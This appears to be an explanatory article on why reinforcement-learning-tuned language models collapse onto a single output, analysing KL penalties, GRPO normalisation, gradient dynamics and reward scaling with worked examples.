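# Collapse onto a single output in language models tuned by reinforcement learning, and the effect of clipped or bounded rewards

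## What does it mean for a tuned model to collapse onto one output?

Reinforcement learning is a common last stage in building a language model. The model writes texts, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring texts more likely. Sometimes training makes one text so likely that the tuned model gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, even when many others would be fine.

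OpenAI saw an extreme case in the early years of the technique. Paul Christiano, who worked there at the time, later described a GPT model that the team had accidentally optimised too far against a scorer for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's text eventually described a wedding party. The plot usually led there sensibly, though in at least one case the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The scorer rated each text separately, so repeating the wedding ending did not lower the score. The account is second-hand, dates from 2022 or before and covers only prompts from a fiction dataset, so it is better treated as a historical anecdote than as a measurement.

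### Completions, rewards and the reference model

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the usual design, in which the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities. A completion is the entire text that a model produces for a prompt, and π(y|x) is the probability of completion y given prompt x. The model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different completions. A completion with probability 0.98 appears in about 98 of 100 runs.

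The reward is a single number given to a completion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program and is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes a learned judge from a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

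In policy gradient training, the policy (the model being trained) repeatedly generates several completions, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make completions with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, subtracts the average score for a group of completions to the same prompt from each completion's score, and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the completion's advantage, which determines whether the update raises or lowers its probability and how strongly. Because probabilities sum to 1, making one completion more likely reduces the total probability of the others, and even a good completion becomes less likely when it scores below the average.

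If the reward is all that counts, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring completion, or on several if they tie exactly, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. The standard counterweight is a charge for leaving the starting point. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π₀, and train the policy to maximise

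expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

The sum runs over all completions. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on completions that were rare in the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) remove the penalty by setting β to zero in their GRPO runs, and they describe this as standard practice.

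Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), measures how spread out the policy is. It is zero when one completion has all the probability and highest when all completions are equally likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity −KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π log π₀, where π₀ is the reference model. The KL penalty therefore favors policies that are spread out and that stay on completions the reference model already made likely.

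### Collapse and displacement

Suppose the prompt asks for a name for a grey cat and the reference model can produce only three completions: "Smoky", "Ash" and a refusal to answer. Only the names are acceptable. The invented figures below show the starting point and two policies that training might produce.

| | Reference model | Refusal removed, odds of the names kept | Collapsed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
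| "Smoky" | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.98 |
| "Ash" | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Entropy (natural log) | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The middle policy is the filtered reference, which is the reference model conditioned on the completion being acceptable. "Smoky" is still five-thirds as likely as "Ash", as it was before training, and no acceptable completion has become less likely.

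The right-hand policy has also eliminated the refusal, so a developer who checked only for acceptable answers could not tell it from the middle one. It has collapsed onto one output, which means that one completion, or one class of equivalent completions, takes nearly all the probability for the prompt. It also shows displacement, which means that as the preferred output became more likely, an acceptable alternative fell below its probability in the reference model, here from 0.30 to 0.02.

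Either can occur without the other. A policy that gave "Smoky" 0.80 and "Ash" 0.20 would have displaced a third of the probability of "Ash", but nobody would call that a collapse. A reference model that already gave "Smoky" 0.98 would look collapsed before any training on a reward. A fall in entropy doesn't establish collapse either, since entropy drops from 1.03 to 0.66 in the harmless case.

The phrase "class of equivalent completions" matters because long texts rarely repeat word for word. OpenAI's sentiment model presumably wrote many different wedding stories, so whether it had collapsed depends on whether those stories count as the same output. In the cat example, "Smoky" and "How about Smoky?" are different strings but make the same suggestion.

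Papers that seem to contradict each other about collapse are sometimes using different thresholds for it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy under the penalty gives some probability to every completion that the reference model could produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the same objective often causes collapse. Both can be right, because a completion with a probability of one in a billion is still possible, but users will almost never see it. The definition that GX-Chen and colleagues use is therefore the useful one for anyone who samples from the model.

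### One prompt or many

The cat example concerns a single prompt. The wedding parties also show sameness across prompts, which is a separate property. A model could give the same reply every time it is asked a particular question, but have a different reply for each question. A model could also steer every conversation to weddings while telling a new story each time.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separately measured variety within a prompt and across prompts in models that summarised Reddit posts. They measured variety within a prompt by comparing 16 summaries of the same post, for each of 500 posts, and variety across prompts by comparing one summary from each post. RLHF substantially reduced variety within a prompt, relative to the same model before reinforcement learning, on two of their three measures,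 one of wording and one of meaning. The drop across prompts was much smaller. The third measure, which counted contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference within or across prompts. The models had 7 billion parameters and are now old, but the distinction between the two kinds of variety is still used.

The two can also be linked, since all prompts share one set of parameters. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked how many different answers a model gave to questions it had not yet solved. After reinforcement learning, the model gave fewer different answers than the base model, even though no correct answer to those questions had yet earned a reward. The paper attributes this to the model narrowing its answers to questions it has solved, an effect that carries over to the rest.

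*Artificial Hivemind* used 26,000 open-ended user queries to distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between different models. It found both, but the similarity between models was more pronounced. That similarity is little evidence of what a particular reward did to a particular policy. Repetition also doesn't prove that a model was trained with reinforcement learning. In 2022 many people blamed RLHF for the stereotyped answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, until OpenAI's documentation listed the model as a product of supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

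### When concentration is wanted

When a prompt has one correct answer, such as a sum, training is meant to concentrate the model's output on that answer. Concentration is also useful for some questions whose answers are uncertain. If a claim is 80% likely given the evidence, replying "probably" every time serves the user better than replying "yes" in four runs out of five and "no" in the fifth.

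A request for a random number between 1 and 10 is the opposite case. Any single reply is acceptable, but a model that always replies 7 has failed, because the user wanted replies spread across the range. An ordinary scalar reward can't measure that spread, since it scores one completion at a time. Requests for cat names, story ideas and jokes fall in between. One good answer is enough for one user, but the lack of variety matters when that user asks again or many users ask the same thing. *Generative AI mode collapse*, on the writer Gwern's site, says the problem persists partly because the default output often gets better, while the missing variety is visible only over a large body of outputs.

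Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to preserve a model's distribution over outputs even in translation or summarisation, where they grant there is a case for caring only about the best output. The probabilities contain information about the model's uncertainty, and the single most likely output is often poor, so methods that draw several samples and combine them do better. The second reason also applies to mathematics. A problem may have one correct result but many valid derivations, and a policy that has settled on one derivation has little else to try when it fails on a harder problem.

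Whether a concentrated policy is a fault depends on the prompt and on which other answers would be acceptable. The reward doesn't always contain that information. For example, a reward model may score "Smoky" slightly above "Ash" for reasons that no user would care about.

### Similar names for different things

The literature has no settled name for collapse onto one output. Korbak and colleagues call it "distribution collapse". GX-Chen and colleagues use both "mode collapse" and "diversity collapse" for it, while Kirk and colleagues reserve "mode collapse" for sameness across prompts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* uses "outcome-level mode collapse" and attributes it to the training objective itself. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses "preference collapse" for a narrower problem, in which people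 disagree about which answer is better and the tuned model virtually disregards the minority. Verma's table of contents lists chapters on advantage collapse, entropy collapse, strategy collapse and routing collapse.

Some similar names refer to different problems. "Reward collapse" in its 2023 sense is a fault of reward models, which can occur without a policy: they end up producing the same distribution of rewards on every prompt, whether the prompt is open-ended or has a single right answer. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a breakdown in training, in which a reasoning model's outputs become too short to reason in and its accuracy drops. In one run with a very small length penalty on wrong answers, the average output shrank from 5,553 tokens to 1,005 within 800 steps, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 88.8% to 65.4%,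 though the outputs could still have differed from one another.

"Advantage collapse" is a loss of training signal. If every completion in a GRPO group gets the same score, each score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. He and colleagues saw this in 28% to 45% of training batches across five model sizes. It can happen without any loss of variety, since sixteen different correct solutions can all score 1. Collapse onto one output does cause it, however, because any fixed reward gives sixteen copies of the same completion the same score. Consistent with this, *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that after training, groups with little variation in score clustered near an average reward of 1. The paper suggests that groups in which every attempt succeeds are especially prone to such low variation once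 the policy is nearly deterministic.

"Mode collapse" is sometimes confused with "model collapse", which usually means the degradation of models that learn from text generated by other models. The ICLR conference site lists a paper called *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, and the research group EleutherAI lists what appears to be the same paper as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. "Mode collapse" is the correct term here because the paper is about the loss of output diversity during fine-tuning.

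"Clipping" also has two meanings. Reward clipping replaces any reward above a ceiling with the ceiling, or any reward below a floor with the floor. Update clipping, which GRPO takes from the older method PPO (proximal policy optimization), limits how much one training step can change a token's probability, without changing the rewards.

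## Why does maximising expected reward favour a single completion?

Without a KL penalty, training on a prompt has only one aim, a high average reward. If pᵢ is the probability of completion i and rᵢ is its reward, that average is

J = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ.

The expected reward J is linear in the probabilities of the completions, because each probability is multiplied by a fixed reward. Moving 0.01 of probability from one completion to another changes J by 0.01 times the difference between their rewards, however the rest of the probability is spread. If one completion has a higher reward than all the others, moving probability to it from any other completion raises J, so J is highest when that completion has probability 1.

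The best policy always gives the completion with the highest reward, however small its lead. Say a reward model gives "Smoky" 1.00 and "Ash" 0.99. A policy that splits its answers evenly gets an average reward of 0.995, and one that always answers "Smoky" gets 1.00. The gain is only about half a percent, but J has no term for variety that could offset it. If the reward for "Ash" were 1.01 instead, the best policy would always answer "Ash". Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, want completions with nearly equal rewards to have nearly equal probabilities, which maximising J can't achieve.

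Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse is a separate problem from poor exploration, where training tries too few of the alternatives, and from a faulty reward, though they grant that both can make it worse. Better exploration makes training more likely to find the top-scoring text, but even if training sampled uniformly from all possible texts, the policy that maximises expected reward would still put all its probability on that one. The same holds if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

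### The gradient for a softmax policy

The linearity argument describes the best policy, and a training run might stop long before reaching it. To see what happens on the way, treat the prompt as a single choice among n completions. The policy has one adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, for each completion, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

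Raising zᵢ makes completion i more likely and all the others less likely. The effect on completion k is

∂pₖ/∂zᵢ = pₖ(1[i=k] − pᵢ),

where 1[i=k] equals 1 if i and k are the same completion and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each effect by the reward rₖ and adding them up gives the effect on J:

∂J/∂zᵢ = Σₖ rₖpₖ(1[i=k] − pᵢ) = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢJ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J).

Gradient ascent in infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, moves each logit at a rate equal to its gradient:

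dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − J).

The term in brackets is the advantage, aᵢ. The factor pᵢ appears because training uses the policy's own samples, so a completion sampled ten times as often as another contributes ten times as many updates.

The logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ is zᵢ − zⱼ, so subtracting one logit's equation from the other's gives

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

This equation is the central theorem of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu. They infer a feedback loop in which a completion with a slightly larger pᵢaᵢ gains probability relative to the others, and its higher probability increases pᵢaᵢ further, until that completion has all the probability. They conclude that the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities diverges exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or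 optimisation algorithm. To prevent it, they change the reward by dividing it by the outcome's estimated probability. The equation is correct, but some of their conclusions don't follow from it.

### Is the divergence exponential?

Consider two completions whose rewards differ by Δ. The better one has advantage a₁ = p₂Δ and the worse one has a₂ = −p₁Δ. Substituting these into the theorem gives

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = 2Δp₁p₂.

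The right-hand side is largest when the two completions are equally likely. By the time the better one has probability 0.99, the log-ratio is growing at only 4% of its maximum rate. As the better completion becomes more likely, its advantage shrinks because J rises towards its reward. The feedback argument omits this effect.

If R is the ratio p₁/p₂, the equation becomes dR/dt = 2ΔR²/(1+R)². The right-hand side approaches 2Δ as R gets large, so R eventually grows about linearly in time, and p₂ falls roughly as 1/(2Δt).

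The same holds for more than two completions. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied softmax policies trained with exact gradients on rewards between 0 and 1. They proved that the gap between J and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and that ordinary gradient steps can't improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, so the policy can't approach collapse exponentially fast.

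Exponential growth does occur under a different update rule, the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities, whereas the ordinary gradient uses the change in the logits. For a softmax policy, this cancels the factor pᵢ and leaves dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ, apart from a constant added to every logit, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The log-ratio then grows at the constant rate rᵢ − rⱼ, so the ratio grows exponentially. In terms of probabilities, the rule is dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − J), the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) also shows. In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues describe a log-ratio that "evolves linearly in their reward difference", which fits the natural gradient better than their own theorem. For steps of finite size, *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that the natural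 gradient converges geometrically at any constant step size.

The table applies the two rules to two completions that start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 1.

| Probability of the better completion | Time under the ordinary gradient | Time under the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.9999 | 5,009 | 9.2 |

The useful comparison is within each column, because a unit of time represents a different amount of computation in each. Under the ordinary gradient, each further tenfold drop in the losing completion's probability eventually takes about ten times as long as the one before, while under the natural gradient it always takes 2.3 units.

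Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that under the ordinary gradient flow, every option below the top reward ends up with probability zero if training goes on forever. They note that the same is true under the replicator equation. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that a softmax policy also converges to the single best option when it trains on its own outputs, weighted by reward, even though this method isn't a policy gradient.

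How far a real run gets towards collapse depends on the reward gap Δ, since every time in the table is divided by it. "Smoky", with its lead of 0.01, would need about 5,400 units to reach 0.99 under the ordinary gradient, a hundred times as long as with a lead of 1. A run could easily end before then. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this delay when the two names are the only completions left. In large groups the standard deviation is then Δ√(p₁p₂), so Δ cancels and the log-ratio grows at 2√(p₁p₂), which means a lead of 0.01 displaces the alternative as quickly as a lead of 1.

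The claim that entropy regularisation makes no difference is harder to defend. Sinha and colleagues make it on the condition that the objective remains expected return, but an entropy bonus changes the objective. Mei and colleagues show that adding τ times the entropy to J moves the best policy to softmax(r/τ), which gives every completion some probability. With τ = 0.1, "Smoky" would get 52.5% and "Ash" 47.5%. A KL penalty also moves the optimum away from a single completion, to the tilted distribution. Later in the paper, Sinha and colleagues say more accurately that such terms oppose collapse and soften its effects.

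### Stuck on a lower-scoring completion

With three or more completions, the probability of the best one can fall before it approaches 1. Mei and colleagues followed the exact gradient for three options with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run the options started with probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and the policy was close to the optimum after 100 steps. In the other they swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best option started at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05. That policy moved towards the second-best option and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

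The log-ratio equation explains the detour. In the slow run J starts at 0.149, so both good options have large advantages, 0.851 for the best and 0.751 for the second-best. But the second-best option is five times as likely, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. Once it dominates, J is close to 0.9, and the best option's logit rises very slowly because its advantage is only about 0.1 and is multiplied by a very small probability. The best option still wins in the end. This contradicts a further claim by Sinha and colleagues, that the initial values of pᵢaᵢ determine the winner and that the process is irreversible once one outcome gets ahead. When rewards differ and the gradient is exact, the initial values determine only which option leads early on.

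The completion a language model collapses onto is likely to be one that was already common and scored fairly well, and may not be the one with the highest score. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that softmax policy gradients can need exponentially many steps, or more, to get within a fixed distance of the optimum when the best action has a probability close to zero. Among all possible long texts, the one with the highest score will almost always start with such a low probability. In practice, training also estimates the gradient from samples, so a completion that never appears in a batch gets no direct update.

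A policy that has collapsed onto one output is also slow to move away from it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model that can succeed, make an error or choose a safe fallback for partial reward. As one outcome becomes more likely, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability remaining on the others, so a policy that nearly always chooses the fallback receives almost no gradient towards success. The result holds for models that generate text token by token, under a mild condition on their logits.

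That extension is useful because real language models don't have a separate logit for each completion. Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether the simple account still holds for a real model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions under one of two names, each about half the time. As Alice, the model answered correctly when the question had the label A and refused when it had the label B. As Bob, it did the reverse. They then used GRPO to reward correct answers on questions with the label A, regardless of which name the model used.

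Alice's share rose to 1 and Bob's fell to 0. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with the label A and fell from 40% to zero on those with the label B, although the underlying questions were identical. Accuracy on the B questions also fell to zero in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. On the training prompts, this shift increased expected reward, because Bob's refusals earned nothing. On the other prompts, it removed the only correct answers the model had been giving. The experiment is good evidence that one class of completions can take over a real model's output. But because the design was artificial and the reward gap between the two names was large, it doesn't show how quickly a lead of 0.01 would have the same effect.

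### Can a fixed reward have a limited effect?

Under the usual update rule, a reward has no fixed total effect, because training can apply it again every time the same completion appears. Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, think this is the flaw to fix. If "pizza" earns a reward of 10 and "cookies" earns 11, PPO keeps raising the logit for "cookies" until it has practically all the probability. Turner and Einhorn would prefer each kind of event to produce a finite amount of change.

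In their worked example, which echoes OpenAI's wedding stories, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two words start out equally likely. The advantage is the reward minus a running estimate of the prompt's value, and the rule adds the advantage to the chosen word's logit. The estimate starts at 0 and, in this extreme case, becomes the latest reward after every try.

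"Wedding" comes up first, with an advantage of 1, and its probability rises to 0.73. The value estimate is now 1, so when "party" comes up, its advantage is −0.5, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 0.82. The estimate drops to 0.5, so a second "party" in a row has zero advantage and changes nothing. When "wedding" comes up again, its advantage is 0.5 and its probability rises to 0.88. Each switch between the words increases the lead of "wedding", and there is no limit to the number of switches.

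Turner's alternative is ACTDE, short for action-conditioned TD error. An ordinary baseline is the same for every completion, so subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged. ACTDE instead subtracts an estimate of the reward for the completion the policy chose. Once that estimate is accurate, the difference is zero and repeating the completion has no further effect. If the estimates start at zero, each logit rises by the completion's reward and then stops. If pizza and cookies start out equally likely, pizza ends up with a probability of 27% and cookies with 73%.

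However, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the rewards. Turner and Einhorn also consider rewards of 10 for pizza and 100 for wireheading, here meaning tampering with the reward. They put the final probability of pizza at 0.02%, but their formula gives about 10⁻³⁹. The policy is technically still mixed, but in practice sampling from it would never produce pizza. If training started from a pretrained model, the simple version of ACTDE would multiply each initial probability by exp(reward), giving the tilted distribution for β = 1.

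Einhorn tested the idea on a three-layer transformer with a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always copied the model's previous move. The best strategy under these rewards was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned to do this almost immediately, with nearly identical results across runs.

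ACTDE did not settle on a single strategy, though its results varied between trials. The model usually alternated at first, then drifted very slowly towards a more even mixture. The authors couldn't tell whether it was converging to the softmax over returns, as the theory predicts, or to equal probabilities. A run with different rewards made them think equal probabilities more likely. They said this would be disappointing if it held generally, because such a policy would retain nothing it had learned from the reward. The results also changed with implementation details such as the loss function. An attempt to compare the two methods on pretrained language models failed because the models couldn't learn the text adventure chosen for the test.

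Commenters on the post disputed the diagnosis. One wrote that oscillating value estimates are a textbook consequence of a constant learning rate and are "not the cause of policy mode collapse". Another reply attributed the collapse more to exploration, because the policy updates greedily on whatever it has observed so far. Turner agreed that a constant learning rate is a problem, but he answered that ACTDE converges even with one and maintained that the oscillation had caused the collapse in his example.

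The policy collapses even under gradient flow, which has none of the suspected faults. Gradient flow uses the exact value of J at every moment, so nothing oscillates, and it takes infinitely small steps and accounts for every completion. The commenters were therefore right that collapse doesn't require oscillation. Better exploration or a smaller learning rate wouldn't prevent collapse, unless the steps shrank so fast that training effectively stopped. Turner's reply about ACTDE doesn't isolate the effect of oscillation, because ACTDE also changes the policy at which training comes to rest. His broader complaint, that the usual advantage allows unlimited reinforcement of one kind of event, is correct.

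One commenter questioned whether unlimited reinforcement is bad, pointing out that a policy that sometimes chooses a slap in the face over ice cream is plainly worse than one that always chooses ice cream. Turner replied that he sees reward as a tool for shaping how the model makes decisions, not as a statement of what is best. He thinks a model can learn to reason correctly without endless reinforcement of the same line of reasoning. By the time the post appeared, he thought RLHF was less responsible for sameness in language models than he had believed when he devised the argument, though he stood by the theory under its assumptions.

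## How do the reward's scale and the KL penalty set the degree of concentration?

The best policy under a KL penalty is the tilted distribution, which multiplies each completion's probability in the reference model by an exponential function of its reward:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. For any policy π, the penalised objective can be rearranged as

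expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the last term is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. Training with a KL penalty therefore has a definite target, π\*, and anyone who knows the rewards and the reference probabilities can calculate how concentrated it is before training starts.

For two completions, Z cancels and leaves the log-odds formula:

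log [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The optimal policy's odds between two outputs depend on their odds in the reference model and on the reward gap divided by β. Multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k, so rewards of 0 and 10 with β = 1 have the same optimum as rewards of 0 and 1 with β = 0.1. Interpreting a value of β therefore requires knowing the reward's scale. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the gaps, and so the optimum, unchanged.

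In the cat-name example, the rewards are 1.00 for "Smoky", 0.99 for "Ash" and 0 for a refusal. Lowering β while keeping these rewards fixed concentrates the optimum on "Smoky". At β = 0.1, the optimum gives "Smoky" 64.8% and "Ash" 35.2%, close to the filtered reference, and refusals almost vanish. The probability of "Smoky" rises to 82% at β = 0.01 and 99.997% at β = 0.001.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues consider two completions that are equally likely in the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward completion more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. No training run would reach that ratio, but training pushes toward it. At β = 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library in early 2025, the ratio would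 be about 12.

### A completion with one chance in a million

Suppose one completion has a probability of one in a million in the reference model and earns a reward of 1, while every other completion earns 0. The formula gives the first completion's probability at the optimum.

| β | Factor by which the odds grow, exp(1/β) | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
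| 0.072 | about 1 million | 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |
| 0.043 | over 10 billion | 99.99% |

Most of the change in the completion's probability happens within a narrow range of reward-to-β ratios. Halving β from 0.108 to 0.054 raises the probability from 1% to 99%. Keeping β at 0.1 and doubling the reward from 1 to 2 raises it from 2.2% to 99.8%.

In general, a completion with reference probability p that earns Δ more than everything else reaches a probability of one half at

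β = Δ / log((1 − p)/p).

For a rare completion, the denominator is almost exactly log(1/p), which is the KL divergence of a policy that always produces that completion. Such a policy gains Δ in reward and incurs a penalty of β log(1/p), and the crossover is where the two are equal. Because p enters through a logarithm, a completion's rarity does little to prevent collapse onto it. A completion a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, still reaches a probability of one half at β = 0.048. Even a text of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, reaches that level at β = 0.014, as long as no other text receives any reward.

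When two completions both earn something, they are equally likely at

β = (r₂ − r₁) / log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)].

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two good outputs. The more common one had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula puts the crossover at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. By β = 0.05, the rarer output should have 96% of the pair's combined probability. The penalty therefore keeps both outputs common only when β is near their crossover. Other pairs of outputs will have different crossovers, so a moderate penalty doesn't preserve variety in general.

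### From β to the share of valid outputs

The same calculation works for a whole class of completions. Dymetman applies it to a verifier that gives 1 to valid outputs and 0 to the rest. If a share A of the reference model's outputs is valid and the developer wants a share μ after training, the required coefficient is

β = 1 / (log [μ/(1 − μ)] + log [(1 − A)/A]).

To reach 90% validity, a weak base model with 10% valid outputs needs a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.23, and a moderate one with 50% needs β = 0.45. A strong base model already at 90% needs no training, which corresponds to an infinite β. Dymetman argues that developers should choose the target validity rate μ, which has a clear meaning, and derive β from it after estimating the base model's validity rate A from a batch of samples.

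In practice A differs from prompt to prompt, while a training run normally has a single β. With β = 0.23, training raises the base model's success rate from 1% to about 45% on a hard prompt, and from 50% to about 99% on an easy one. The same β can therefore be far too weak to limit concentration on easy prompts even when the model still fails most attempts at hard ones.

The formula gives only the total probability of valid outputs. These outputs all earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to valid outputs. Trained models often don't behave this way, more because of ties between equally rewarded outputs than because of the reward's scale.

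### Does a nonzero probability for every completion rule out collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues from the tilted distribution that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The paper trains a generator to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and a second model to catch them, a method that requires the generator's errors to stay varied. If π₀(y) is positive for every output, then the product of π₀(y) and the exponential is also positive, and the paper concludes that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

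That guarantee allows almost any degree of concentration. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.043, each of the other completions keeps a positive probability, but their combined probability falls from 99.9999% under the reference model to 0.01%. A user would need about 10,000 samples, on average, to see one of them. The paper adds that the optimum concentrates near the best-scoring outputs as the coefficient approaches zero.

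If a completion's reward is Δ below the highest reward, the KL penalty keeps its probability from falling below π₀(y) exp(−Δ/β). With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the completion keeps at least 1/22,026 of its starting probability, but with β = 0.001 the bound is too small to matter. The bound depends on the ratio Δ/β, which a ceiling on the reward can sometimes reduce. An entropy bonus, which the paper also uses, likewise gives little protection when its coefficient is small relative to the reward gap.

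### How GRPO cancels the scale of the reward

Everything so far assumes that training uses the raw reward. GRPO instead subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so shifting or rescaling the rewards doesn't change the resulting advantages (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*).

Suppose one completion in a group of eight succeeds. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ 2.65. If the reward for success is 10, its deviation from the mean and the standard deviation are both ten times as large, so the advantage is still 2.65. It is also 2.65 if the best completion scores 0.501 and the other seven score 0.500. In a group of two, the better completion always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever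 the gap between their rewards.

In the cat-name example, this can make GRPO penalise one of two nearly tied names. Suppose a group contains four samples of "Smoky", three of "Ash" and one refusal. The refusal accounts for nearly all the spread in rewards, so "Smoky" gets an advantage of 0.39, "Ash" gets 0.36, and the update favours both. Once the model stops refusing, a typical group has five samples of "Smoky" and three of "Ash", which get advantages of 0.77 and −1.29. The reward for "Ash" is still 0.99, but GRPO now penalises it more than three times as strongly as it encouraged it before.

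Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the amplification of small reward differences. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) adds the constant to the variance and uses 0.00001 in its plots. That value would suppress only the smallest differences. If one completion in eight had a higher reward than the rest, its advantage would be 2.63 for a lead of 0.1, 1.91 for a lead of 0.01 and 0.28 for a lead of 0.001.

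Some of these small differences will be noise in the scorer. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the division gives the error in a prompt's gradient estimate a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Prompts whose samples all score about the same therefore get the noisiest updates.

### What the division does to β

If the KL penalty sits outside the division, cancelling the reward's scale doesn't cancel β. It means that the spread of rewards under the current policy replaces the scale the developer chose. Mroueh works this out for rewards of 0 and 1. Each round of training takes its advantages from the previous round's policy and then solves the penalised problem exactly. If the previous policy succeeded with probability p, the standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the new log-odds of success are

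log-odds in the reference model + 1/(βσ).

With the raw reward, the shift would be 1/β. Since σ is never more than one half, dividing by it at least halves the effective β, and reduces it much more when success is very rare or very common. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.1, the raw reward gives the rare completion a probability of 2.2%. If Mroueh's rounds converge, they give it a probability of at least 99.8%.

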